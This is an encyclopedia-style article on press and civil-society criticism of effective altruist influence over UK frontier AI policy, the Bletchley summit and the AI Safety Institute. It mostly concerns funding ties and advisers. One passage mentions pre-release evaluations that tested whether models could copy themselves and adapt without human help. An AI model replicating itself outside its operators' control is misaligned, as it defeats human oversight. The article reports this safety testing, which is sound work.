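# Press and civil-society criticism of effective altruist influence on UK frontier AI policy

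## Background: effective altruism, the taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the British government made the risks of the most advanced AI systems a priority. It set up a taskforce to study them, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and then made the taskforce a permanent institute. Journalists, trade unions, rights groups and academics objected that people tied to effective altruism had shaped this agenda. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with roots in Oxford, and much of its money comes from American technology fortunes. The critics said the people tied to it thought alike, worried about speculative catastrophes, and crowded out researchers who study the damage AI systems already do.

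### The movement and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its British side began in Oxford in 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. Another group, 80,000 Hours, applied the same test to choosing a career. In 2011 the two groups voted to name their shared umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism. Much of the early work addressed global poverty through malaria nets, deworming pills and cash for poor households. To choose between causes, effective altruists ask how much good solving a problem would do, how far extra effort would solve it, and how few people are already working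 on it.

Many in the movement later took up longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them than have ever lived, and that people today can affect how those lives go or whether they happen at all. Anyone who accepts all three claims has strong reason to work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In theory, even a tiny reduction in such a risk can outweigh saving a very large number of people today, though effective altruists do not openly endorse the extreme form of this conclusion. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and still give to health charities.

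Effective altruism's concern with AI came largely from the rationalists, an overlapping community based online and in the Bay Area that wrote early and at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Its main forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members study probability and common errors of human judgement. They feared that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. From the late 2000s the rationalists, the early effective altruists in Oxford and academics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began to converge. AI seemed to meet the movement's own criteria for a good cause, because the stakes were enormous if the fear was right and hardly anyone was working on it.

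Most of the money that followed came from Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker linked to EA. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its funding of AI safety to 2015 and says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the things that money supported, which is one reason critics treat an Open Philanthropy grant as a tie to the movement.

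Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, reported that the grantmaker had given $2.3 billion by April 2023, with nearly half going to global health and development and $280 million to AI. Tiratelli, a sociologist writing for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, called the AI portion "AI ethics", a term that effective altruism's critics usually use in this dispute. British universities received some of the money. By Tiratelli's account, the Future of Humanity Institute had recently received $13 million from Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another large donor, had helped to start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

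### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's biggest funders and most famous advocates. He made his fortune with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his FTX Foundation began funding effective altruist organisations in 2021. He lost his fortune in November 2022. According to Tiratelli, most of the money in his trading firm, Alameda, turned out to be tokens that FTX had created. By the end of the year, Bankman-Fried was in New York facing charges of fraud and money laundering. He admitted to a Vox journalist that "the ethics stuff" he had promoted was "mostly a front". *Time* magazine then reported that several leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, had heard repeated warnings about his unethical and duplicitous behaviour, though not about specific crimes.

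The scandal was American, but the movement's best-known philosophers and its central charity were in Oxford, and the movement had had a book on the bestseller lists only two months earlier. A group that asked for trust because of its moral seriousness had taken a fortune from an alleged fraudster. This had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but British reporters now treated a connection to EA as something to expose, and organisations began to distance themselves from the movement. Labour for the Long Term told Tiratelli that it aligned itself with neither longtermism nor effective altruism. Suspicion sometimes went beyond the evidence. The first version of Tiratelli's article, published on 7 April 2023, stated that several of Bankman-Fried's fellow leaders in EA had known of the fraud for years. Novara corrected it two weeks later.

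### Research on present harms

Other researchers had been studying AI for years without much interest in extinction. The academics and campaigners in this group work mainly on present harms, the damage AI systems already do, and their field is often called AI ethics or algorithmic accountability. These harms include surveillance, unfair treatment at work and biased decisions that cost people jobs or loans. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The safety researchers came from other disciplines and, to a large extent, from one close-knit community. In many cases the two groups had barely dealt with each other.

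In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study AI's present harms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks while ignoring harm the industry was already causing.

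Bristow and colleagues collected the grievances on each side. Present-harms researchers complained that the safety camp put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence and seldom explained how AI would cause one. They saw the camp as a cloistered group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent and secular backgrounds, that claimed to speak for humanity. They also thought it was better organised than they were, and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. They believed its warnings distracted regulators and funders and helped AI companies recruit. Some traced the whole safety agenda to eugenics. Some of these researchers had also suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, and had then heard safety advocates dismiss those harms as "pet issues".

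Safety researchers replied that their critics answered arguments with insults. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" did not show that its successors would be controllable, and nobody had a method for ensuring it. If the researchers were right about the danger, concentrating on bias alone would do little to prevent it.

The two camps differed over both facts and values. Safety researchers generally expected that people would eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while present-harms researchers thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also focused on the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, whereas present-harms researchers put first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues nevertheless regard the two camps as caricatures. Both distrusted the companies' commitment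 to responsible AI and backed many of the same regulations, and members of each camp disagreed among themselves.

### What happened, 2023 to 2026

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, chaired the taskforce and then the institute. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of the government's research agency ARIA, was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

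- 29 March 2023: Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It proposed five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) for existing regulators to apply, with no new legislation at first.
- 24 April 2023: Sunak and the technology secretary announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn from massive data sets and can do many kinds of task. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the new body as a means to national capability, economic growth and better public services, as well as to safe and reliable AI.
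- 24 May 2023: Sunak met three company heads, whom Inquirer Technology's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* named as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".
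- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, including leaders of the same three companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the experts' warning of the week before.
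- 18 June 2023: Hogarth became chair of the taskforce, with safety research as a key focus before the summit. Under the terms in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.
- 7 September 2023: The taskforce took a new name, which Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its first progress report, attributed to the significance of frontier risks. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister, told the Lords that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
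- 26 October 2023: Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: The summit met at Bletchley Park, with a planned limit of around 100 participants. Its subject was frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The agenda concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other national and international processes.
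- 2 November 2023: The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute with Hogarth still in the chair, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed. The taskforce's work on public-sector uses of AI and on national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a Lords committee that the institute was not a regulator.
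- July 2024: Labour won the general election and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
- July 2026: Andy Burnham became prime minister. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, reported that the institute had been the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They looked to a newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science, and Trade to steer AI policy.

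### Five claims inside the criticism

Critics usually told this history as a single story of influence, but that story contains five claims. Any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

The simplest claim is that people who belonged to the effective altruism movement, or took money from its funders, worked in government or advised it. Grant records, CVs and declarations of interest can settle that. It is harder to establish whether the advisers shared an outlook, so that rival views went unheard, because that depends on what they believed. A grant is weak evidence of belief, since Open Philanthropy funded malaria prevention as well as AI research, and safety researchers disagree among themselves.

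The charge of exclusion concerns people who were not invited or consulted, so the evidence for it is in invitation lists and consultation records. How widely the taskforce consulted is a separate question from how like-minded its members were. The charge of displacement is that attention to extinction led the government to do less about present harms than it would have otherwise. Proving this requires showing what the government would have done in 2023 without that attention, and Bristow and colleagues note that the two camps dispute how far they compete for resources at all.

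Another claim is that AI companies benefited. The strongest form of this claim is regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it is meant to oversee. This claim does not depend on effective altruist influence, since the heads of three companies had direct access to the prime minister in May 2023.

In practice, critics combined these claims. Days before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, reported criticism of "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", which covers both exclusion and displacement. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) inferred the decisions taskforce members might make from their backgrounds, and so relied on evidence of links as evidence of outcomes. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out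 that Hassabis and his fellow DeepMind founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company. This commercial tie between an adviser and the founders of an AI laboratory is not evidence about effective altruism, although the dossier's references also include the movement's online forum and Open Philanthropy's grant pages.

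## Press reports of effective altruist networks in Westminster and Downing Street

British reporting on effective altruism's political links had begun by 7 April 2023, when Novara Media published an article by Tiratelli, seventeen days before Sunak announced the Foundation Model Taskforce. The article dealt mainly with money in and around Parliament. In September, Politico Europe claimed that people close to the movement had helped to turn the prime minister's attention towards existential risk. Public registers can confirm much of what Tiratelli wrote. The Politico Europe claim is harder to check because it concerns the cause of a decision, and several other causes were at work in the same months.

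### Novara Media and money in Parliament

Tiratelli's main example was Wes Streeting, then Labour's shadow health secretary. He reported that a new group, Labour for the Long Term, had given Streeting £30,000 in 2022 for a policy adviser. According to declarations republished by TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs, the gift was in kind. The group supplied an adviser two days a week at a cost of £2,500 a month, and Streeting registered the arrangement on 22 August 2022. A full year at that rate comes to £30,000, but the September 2024 edition of the register lists the value as £7,500, or three months' worth. The adviser was a small part of the roughly £260,000 in donations to Streeting listed in that edition.

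Labour for the Long Term denied any tie to longtermism or effective altruism, quoting an article by Keir Starmer about making the world safer for the next generation. It would not name its donors, saying only that they were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity. Tiratelli called the group's name "rather incriminating", but the name is not evidence of who funded it. Streeting was in opposition with a health brief, so he had no part in the decisions Sunak's government took on AI that year. He later joined the cabinet, and TheyWorkForYou's *Register of Interests* (2026) lists him as defence secretary in November 2026.

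The evidence of ties to effective altruism was firmer for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, because its donors were openly linked to the movement. All-party groups are informal associations of MPs and peers with no official powers. Tiratelli reported that this one, under the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous, had received £242,000 from prominent supporters of effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and was among the twenty richest groups of its kind. Tiratelli did not trace any decision to this funding.

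He also described the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that two former civil servants had set up. It received more than £2 million a year, much of it from Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris. That was a lot for a new think tank but not unusual for Westminster, where the left-leaning IPPR raised £2.7 million in 2021.

An unnamed source in the Cabinet Office told Tiratelli that the movement's research centres had built a "revolving door" with the civil service. His examples were the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Impactful Government Careers, a mentoring service that a civil servant ran during a career break with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The service had helped start several informal networks of officials interested in longtermism. These examples show that the movement was recruiting in Whitehall and that some officials welcomed it, but not how many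 people went between the movement and the civil service or whether any of them worked on AI.

There was less evidence above the level of officials. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had called himself an "advocate" of effective altruism in 2016, and Tiratelli mentioned rumours that Johnson had read one of the movement's key texts while prime minister. Some Labour frontbenchers had publicly endorsed Labour for the Long Term. Tiratelli printed no reply from Streeting, Charalambous or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

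On 20 April, Novara corrected the error about who had known of the FTX fraud and withdrew a statement that Bankman-Fried had described the movement to Vox as a cover for the fraud, but it changed none of the claims about Britain. Tiratelli was not hostile to the movement's original purpose, and disclosed that he had given away a tenth of his income since 2014. He objected that effective altruists kept choosing market solutions, above all in housing, where they favoured letting streets vote on new development. He listed AI among the movement's concerns but did not mention Sunak or the government's AI policy.

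The headline's word "infiltrating" also fits poorly with some of the lobbying, which was done openly. Before the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in 2021, Toby Ord submitted a paper to a parliamentary inquiry under his own name. *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, which was publicly available on Parliament's website, argued that British planning for extreme risks was deficient. It included costed recommendations and a breakdown of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

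### Politico Europe's story and its retellings

Politico Europe published Laurie Clarke's article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit. Later critics of the summit relied on it heavily. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, quoted its main claim, that some key advisers' sympathy with effective altruist concerns and Sunak's close contact with the heads of AI laboratories with longstanding ties to the movement had "helped push 'existential risk' right up the UK's policy agenda".

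Byline Times cited the same article for its concerns about the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The taskforce had taken on the center as a partner. The Citizens also cited the article in a dossier that blamed both Big Tech and effective altruism for the summit's agenda.

Clarke was fairly careful, writing that the advisers and company heads "helped", which allows for other causes, and describing sympathy with the movement's concerns rather than membership of it. Orlowski, a columnist writing for the online magazine *spiked*, turned this into a claim that effective altruists had managed to "hijack" the summit. He added that the movement had funded dozens of political advisers in the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party, but named none of the British ones. Streeting's part-time adviser is the nearest documented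 case, and the group that paid for the adviser denied being part of the movement.

Official replies were scarce. Byline Times asked DSIT how its conflict-of-interest rules applied to the taskforce's members, and the department did not respond. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, came closest to answering the causal claim just before the summit. He said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak had picked existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. That diplomatic reason would make sense whether or not any adviser had ties to effective altruists.

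By the end of the year the criticism was harsher, with Orlowski (2023) writing in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* that "the weirdos have captured Westminster." His best evidence was that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, and two years later existential risk was the subject of a world summit. He attributed this change to "tech-bro advisers" and about $500 million of the movement's money, a figure he took from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. A Whitehall insider told him that anyone who questioned the new view would have no career in government.

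Much of Orlowski's argument depends on his belief that the danger is imaginary. If it were, the spread of the fear through government would need a special explanation, such as a cult with rich backers. But if the danger was at least plausible, ministers could simply have found the warnings convincing. Orlowski put the chance of a product like ChatGPT threatening humanity at nil, whereas the safety researchers were worried about much more capable successors. Three years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed to AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to weaponise language models, and said the decision to create the institute looked shrewder "with each passing day".

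### Other explanations for Sunak's turn

The government changed its mind about AI risk quickly. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace British AI policy over a decade in which ministers and peers mostly worried about bias, transparency and jobs. All three work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so they are not outsiders to this dispute, but the documents they cite are public. In 2018 a Lords committee judged that AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. In July 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. The white paper of 29 March 2023 still called it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically. Eight weeks later, Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies.

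Effective altruist networks were in place long before the sudden change in the spring of 2023, so their presence alone cannot explain it. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dated from 2012, Cummings had worked in No 10 from July 2019 to November 2020, and Ord had made his case to Parliament. Johnson warned the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy immediately followed.

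OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak took office, and it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. The release explains why a prime minister would suddenly take an interest in AI, but it explains less well why he focused on loss of control and extinction rather than fraud, copyright or jobs. The network explanation still helps there, since people who had spent years preparing an argument about dangerous AI were ready with it when ministers began asking.

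*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a long *New Statesman* article drawing on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, is the most detailed account of who spoke to ministers, and it focuses mainly on other people. Its central figure is Henry de Zoete, who joined Downing Street in 2022. He had worked with Cummings at the education department and on the campaign to leave the EU, and he knew Altman from a spell in Silicon Valley. De Zoete told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice, and Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

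Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, also met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister. Hinton told Burghart that superintelligence carried huge risks, but according to someone who was there, his most pressing worry was its ability to persuade people. Hinton said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and that a superintelligent system might do far more.

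In Dunn's account, company executives and a famous scientist warned the government directly, through de Zoete, an adviser from Cummings's circle. Cummings's 2016 remark links that circle only weakly to effective altruism. The circle mainly wanted to remake the civil service around science and data, and having worked with Cummings is no evidence of what de Zoete believed about the far future.

Clifford was another channel. According to a profile in TIME, he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies and helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. He told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until then, none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic.

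#### The meeting of May 2023

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, describes how Sunak himself pressed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on the risks of AI. After a polite exchange about economic opportunities, he surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit and persuaded each of them to let the government test new models before release.

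The dates do not quite fit, because the UK government published its statement on the meeting on 24 May and the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Sunak may have seen the text early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or the two witnesses may have remembered separate conversations as one. The government's statement does confirm that existential threats came up at the meeting.

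Accounts also differ on who wanted a summit. In the magazine's version, Sunak issued the invitation, while Ritchie and colleagues write that the three company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit, though both could be true. The Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that a global summit be held in London by the end of 2019.

If the magazine's account is right, the prime minister was already worried about AI when he met the executives that day. The account does not establish how he came to worry. Altman and others had briefed him earlier, and his staff had presumably prepared him for the meeting.

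#### The extinction statement

Many observers at the time thought public warnings had moved Sunak. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, wrote on the media-law blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" a supposedly pro-technology prime minister into action. Dragoş Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, dated the change earlier. He told ITPro Today that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter calling for a pause, and that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then.

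Sunak gave the same kind of reason himself in June, when he told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. The argument also persuaded people who had no stake in effective altruism. A writer in The Spectator, a conservative magazine, argued for regulation that year partly on the ground that the heads of all the major laboratories had signed the extinction statement.

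However, the statement of 30 May probably came too late to be the cause. Sunak had discussed existential threats six days before it appeared, and he announced the summit eight days after. The statement more likely gave him public justification for a course he had already chosen. The March letter fits the dates better. Its signatories included Hogarth and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge existential-risk centre. If that letter persuaded Sunak, people concerned with existential risk did influence British policy, but by arguing in public rather than by placing friends in government.

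#### Sunak's own interests

Sunak also had political reasons to take up the subject. Growth was weak, the Conservatives were unpopular, and an election was due by January 2025. He had spent time in Silicon Valley and had many connections there. Observers told ITPro Today that the summit was a bid to recover British influence after Brexit, and critics saw it as image-building and an attempt to court technology companies. The Institute for Government called his effort to lead the global response to AI bold and risky. Sunak said in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

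White's explanation about the G7 gives a reason for choosing extreme risks in particular, whereas ambition alone might have led to a summit on any fashionable subject. The G7 was already working on a code of conduct for AI companies, and the EU had its AI Act. No other government had taken the lead on catastrophic risk, so a prime minister who wanted to lead on something could have led on that.

Critics have since pointed to what Sunak did after leaving office. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he applied that year to take a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic, and Dunn reports that he also took an advisory role at Microsoft. These jobs fit the picture of a politician at ease with technology executives, but they came two years after the decisions in question and are weak evidence of why he made them.

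### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Effective altruist influence is difficult to separate from company influence because the two overlap. Clarke noted the laboratories' ties to the movement. Byline Times pointed out that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Orlowski noted that the grantmaker's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. When Anthropic's executives warned the government about their own models, a critic could reasonably see this as company lobbying, the spread of the movement's ideas, or both.

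The most useful evidence would be the papers that went to Sunak between November 2022 and May 2023. They would support Clarke's account if they showed officials or advisers with ties to the movement recommending a focus on existential risk before the companies gave their briefing. If the subject appeared only afterwards, the companies would look more important. Notes in which No 10 discussed gaps in the G7's work, or how a summit would look before an election, would support the explanations based on Sunak's interests. Testimony from de Zoete, Clifford or Sunak would also help, although each has reason to remember his own role favourably.

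A comparison with Washington gives some indirect evidence. According to Dunn, the White House heard the warning from OpenAI and Anthropic before Downing Street did, and Orlowski reports that the movement was also funding advisers in the Senate. Yet in October 2023 the White House mainly emphasised bias, displaced workers and national security, while Sunak talked about losing control of AI completely, although President Biden's executive order also required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests. If both capitals had the warnings and the network, these are not enough to explain why Britain's emphasis differed. Sunak's own aims, and his need for a subject that larger powers had not taken, then become more important. Clarke's explanation could still hold in a narrower form, in which a few sympathetic advisers mattered a great deal because they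 worked so close to the prime minister.

Critics who speak of capture also have to explain why people worried about existential risk got a summit and a well-funded research body, but no binding rules on the companies. Hogarth had signed a letter asking for a pause and new regulatory authorities, and Sunak's government delivered neither. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank in Tiratelli's article, was still complaining that moving too slowly left both existing and new harms unaddressed. This looks like influence over what the government discussed and studied, but much less over what it was prepared to require.

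The institute outlasted both Sunak and Starmer, which suggests it was more than Sunak's bid for a legacy. Its survival is only weak evidence about the network, because several of the people involved also kept roles after Sunak left. Starmer's government, for example, asked Clifford to write its plan for AI and economic growth.

### The label in 2025 and 2026

The charge later became much more prominent in the United States, where officials used it to argue against regulation. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Weiss-Blatt, whose work Orlowski had used two years earlier. She had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz,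 Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

By September 2026, the Pentagon was publicly attacking effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects several examples, including a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism." Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His under-secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". The administration had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted its demands.

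Forlini attributes the campaign to the administration's wish to avoid AI regulation. Officials feared that the US would fall behind China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Effective altruists were also convenient opponents, since surveys show they are mostly left-leaning, young, white, male and highly educated. The attacks had not calmed the public. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

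Most of the British critics of 2023 had different aims from Trump's officials. The Citizens and Byline Times complained that a fixation on far-off catastrophe was letting technology companies escape scrutiny for harm they were already doing, and wanted those companies held to account. Trump's officials used the same label to resist controls on the industry. Orlowski, who thought the fear of AI was a fantasy and also complained about new regulation, was closer in his views to the Americans than to the British campaigners.

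In Britain, suspicion seems to have shifted from effective altruism to the AI industry. Dunn's April 2026 article on the capture of Westminster never mentions effective altruism. Dunn is suspicious of technology companies, their lobbyists and AI enthusiasts in government. Dunn counted 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company, and listed the former ministers and executives who had moved between the industry and public bodies. Dunn even treats the safety agenda as something Meta opposed, recalling that Nick Clegg, then the company's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was "putting people off AI". PoliticsHome has also profiled technology insiders who advise politicians, including a former head of communications at Google DeepMind who now sits on the Treasury's board.

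Recent critics of the institute have also focused on its powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praised the institute's work but warned that it cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

The people of 2023 were still in place when this change of target came about. On the day Forlini's article appeared in September 2026, the government promoted Jade Leung from the institute's chief technology officer to its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. De Zoete, who had arranged the companies' briefing for Sunak's government, is now one of the institute's two directors. In November 2026 he signed its public letter to the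 prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

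## The taskforce's membership and the charge that its members thought alike

The Citizens investigated whether the government's technical advisers shared the sympathy for effective altruism found around the prime minister. Byline Times published the investigation on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The group examined the careers and funding of people connected with the taskforce and identified two as effective altruists: Paul Christiano and David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor who works on machine learning. It also criticised Clifford and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but for commercial ties, mostly to Google and DeepMind.

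### The entries on Christiano and Krueger

Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He ran an alignment team at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, and sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The Citizens described a tight circle around him, noting that in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which also received money from funders linked to the movement. Byline Times added that Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that took $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022.

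Some of this was already public, and The Citizens cited the "relationship disclosures" section of Open Philanthropy's web page for the OpenAI grant. The group asked why the government had brought a former employee of a major AI company into a body responsible for overseeing AI, and how his links to OpenAI and effective altruism had helped him.

That question assumes that the links did help. A simpler explanation for his appointment is that he was one of the best-known researchers in the field. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The taskforce wanted to do very similar work. It was still awkward that a member of the advisory board had founded one of the taskforce's partner organisations, but this possible conflict of interest is weak evidence that the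 board thought alike.

Krueger led a Cambridge research group on deep learning and alignment. He had studied under Bengio at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and had helped Mila obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. He had also worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, advising people who wanted careers in alignment. The Citizens asked why the government had put someone with such close financial ties to the movement at the core of its policymaking, rather than experts "with a different outlook towards Artificial Intelligence". This is the most direct form of the charge that the taskforce's members thought alike. Byline Times omitted the question, and its entry on Krueger ends with his funding.

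The word "core" overstates Krueger's position. In its September progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said only that he would work with it while it scoped its research programme before the summit. *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, in Computer Weekly, called the role consultative.

DSIT did not answer questions about its conflict-of-interest rules or about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and it did not respond to a general request for comment. The published article therefore contains no defence of either appointment.

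### What the $2.3 million was

Byline Times reported that Krueger had "personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies". The dossier lists five grants behind this figure: $1 million and $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $10,000 from the EA Foundation's fund. They add up to $2.34 million, so the reported total is right, but the word "personally" is Byline Times's and does not appear in the dossier.

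The $880,000 came from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors. The fund's records for the first half of 2021 list a $1 million grant to Krueger's research group at Cambridge, paid through the charity Cambridge in America. That is $120,000 more than the amount in the dossier.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) probably explains the gap. The fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, had agreed to give Krueger's group up to $200,000. Its managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support him too and wanted to share the cost, so the two funds arranged that the first $120,000 of any such grant would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. Subtracting $120,000 from $1 million leaves exactly $880,000. The Citizens seems to have deducted the repayment and so avoided counting the same money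 twice.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant was for computing and researchers' salaries. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed it, wrote that Krueger planned to support new PhD students and buy hardware. The Cambridge laboratory Krueger was joining had only about two graphics processors per student. Of the grants whose terms are public, this one comes closest to money Krueger personally received. The fund named him as the grantee and did not restrict how he spent the money, though the grant's stated purpose was to build a research group.

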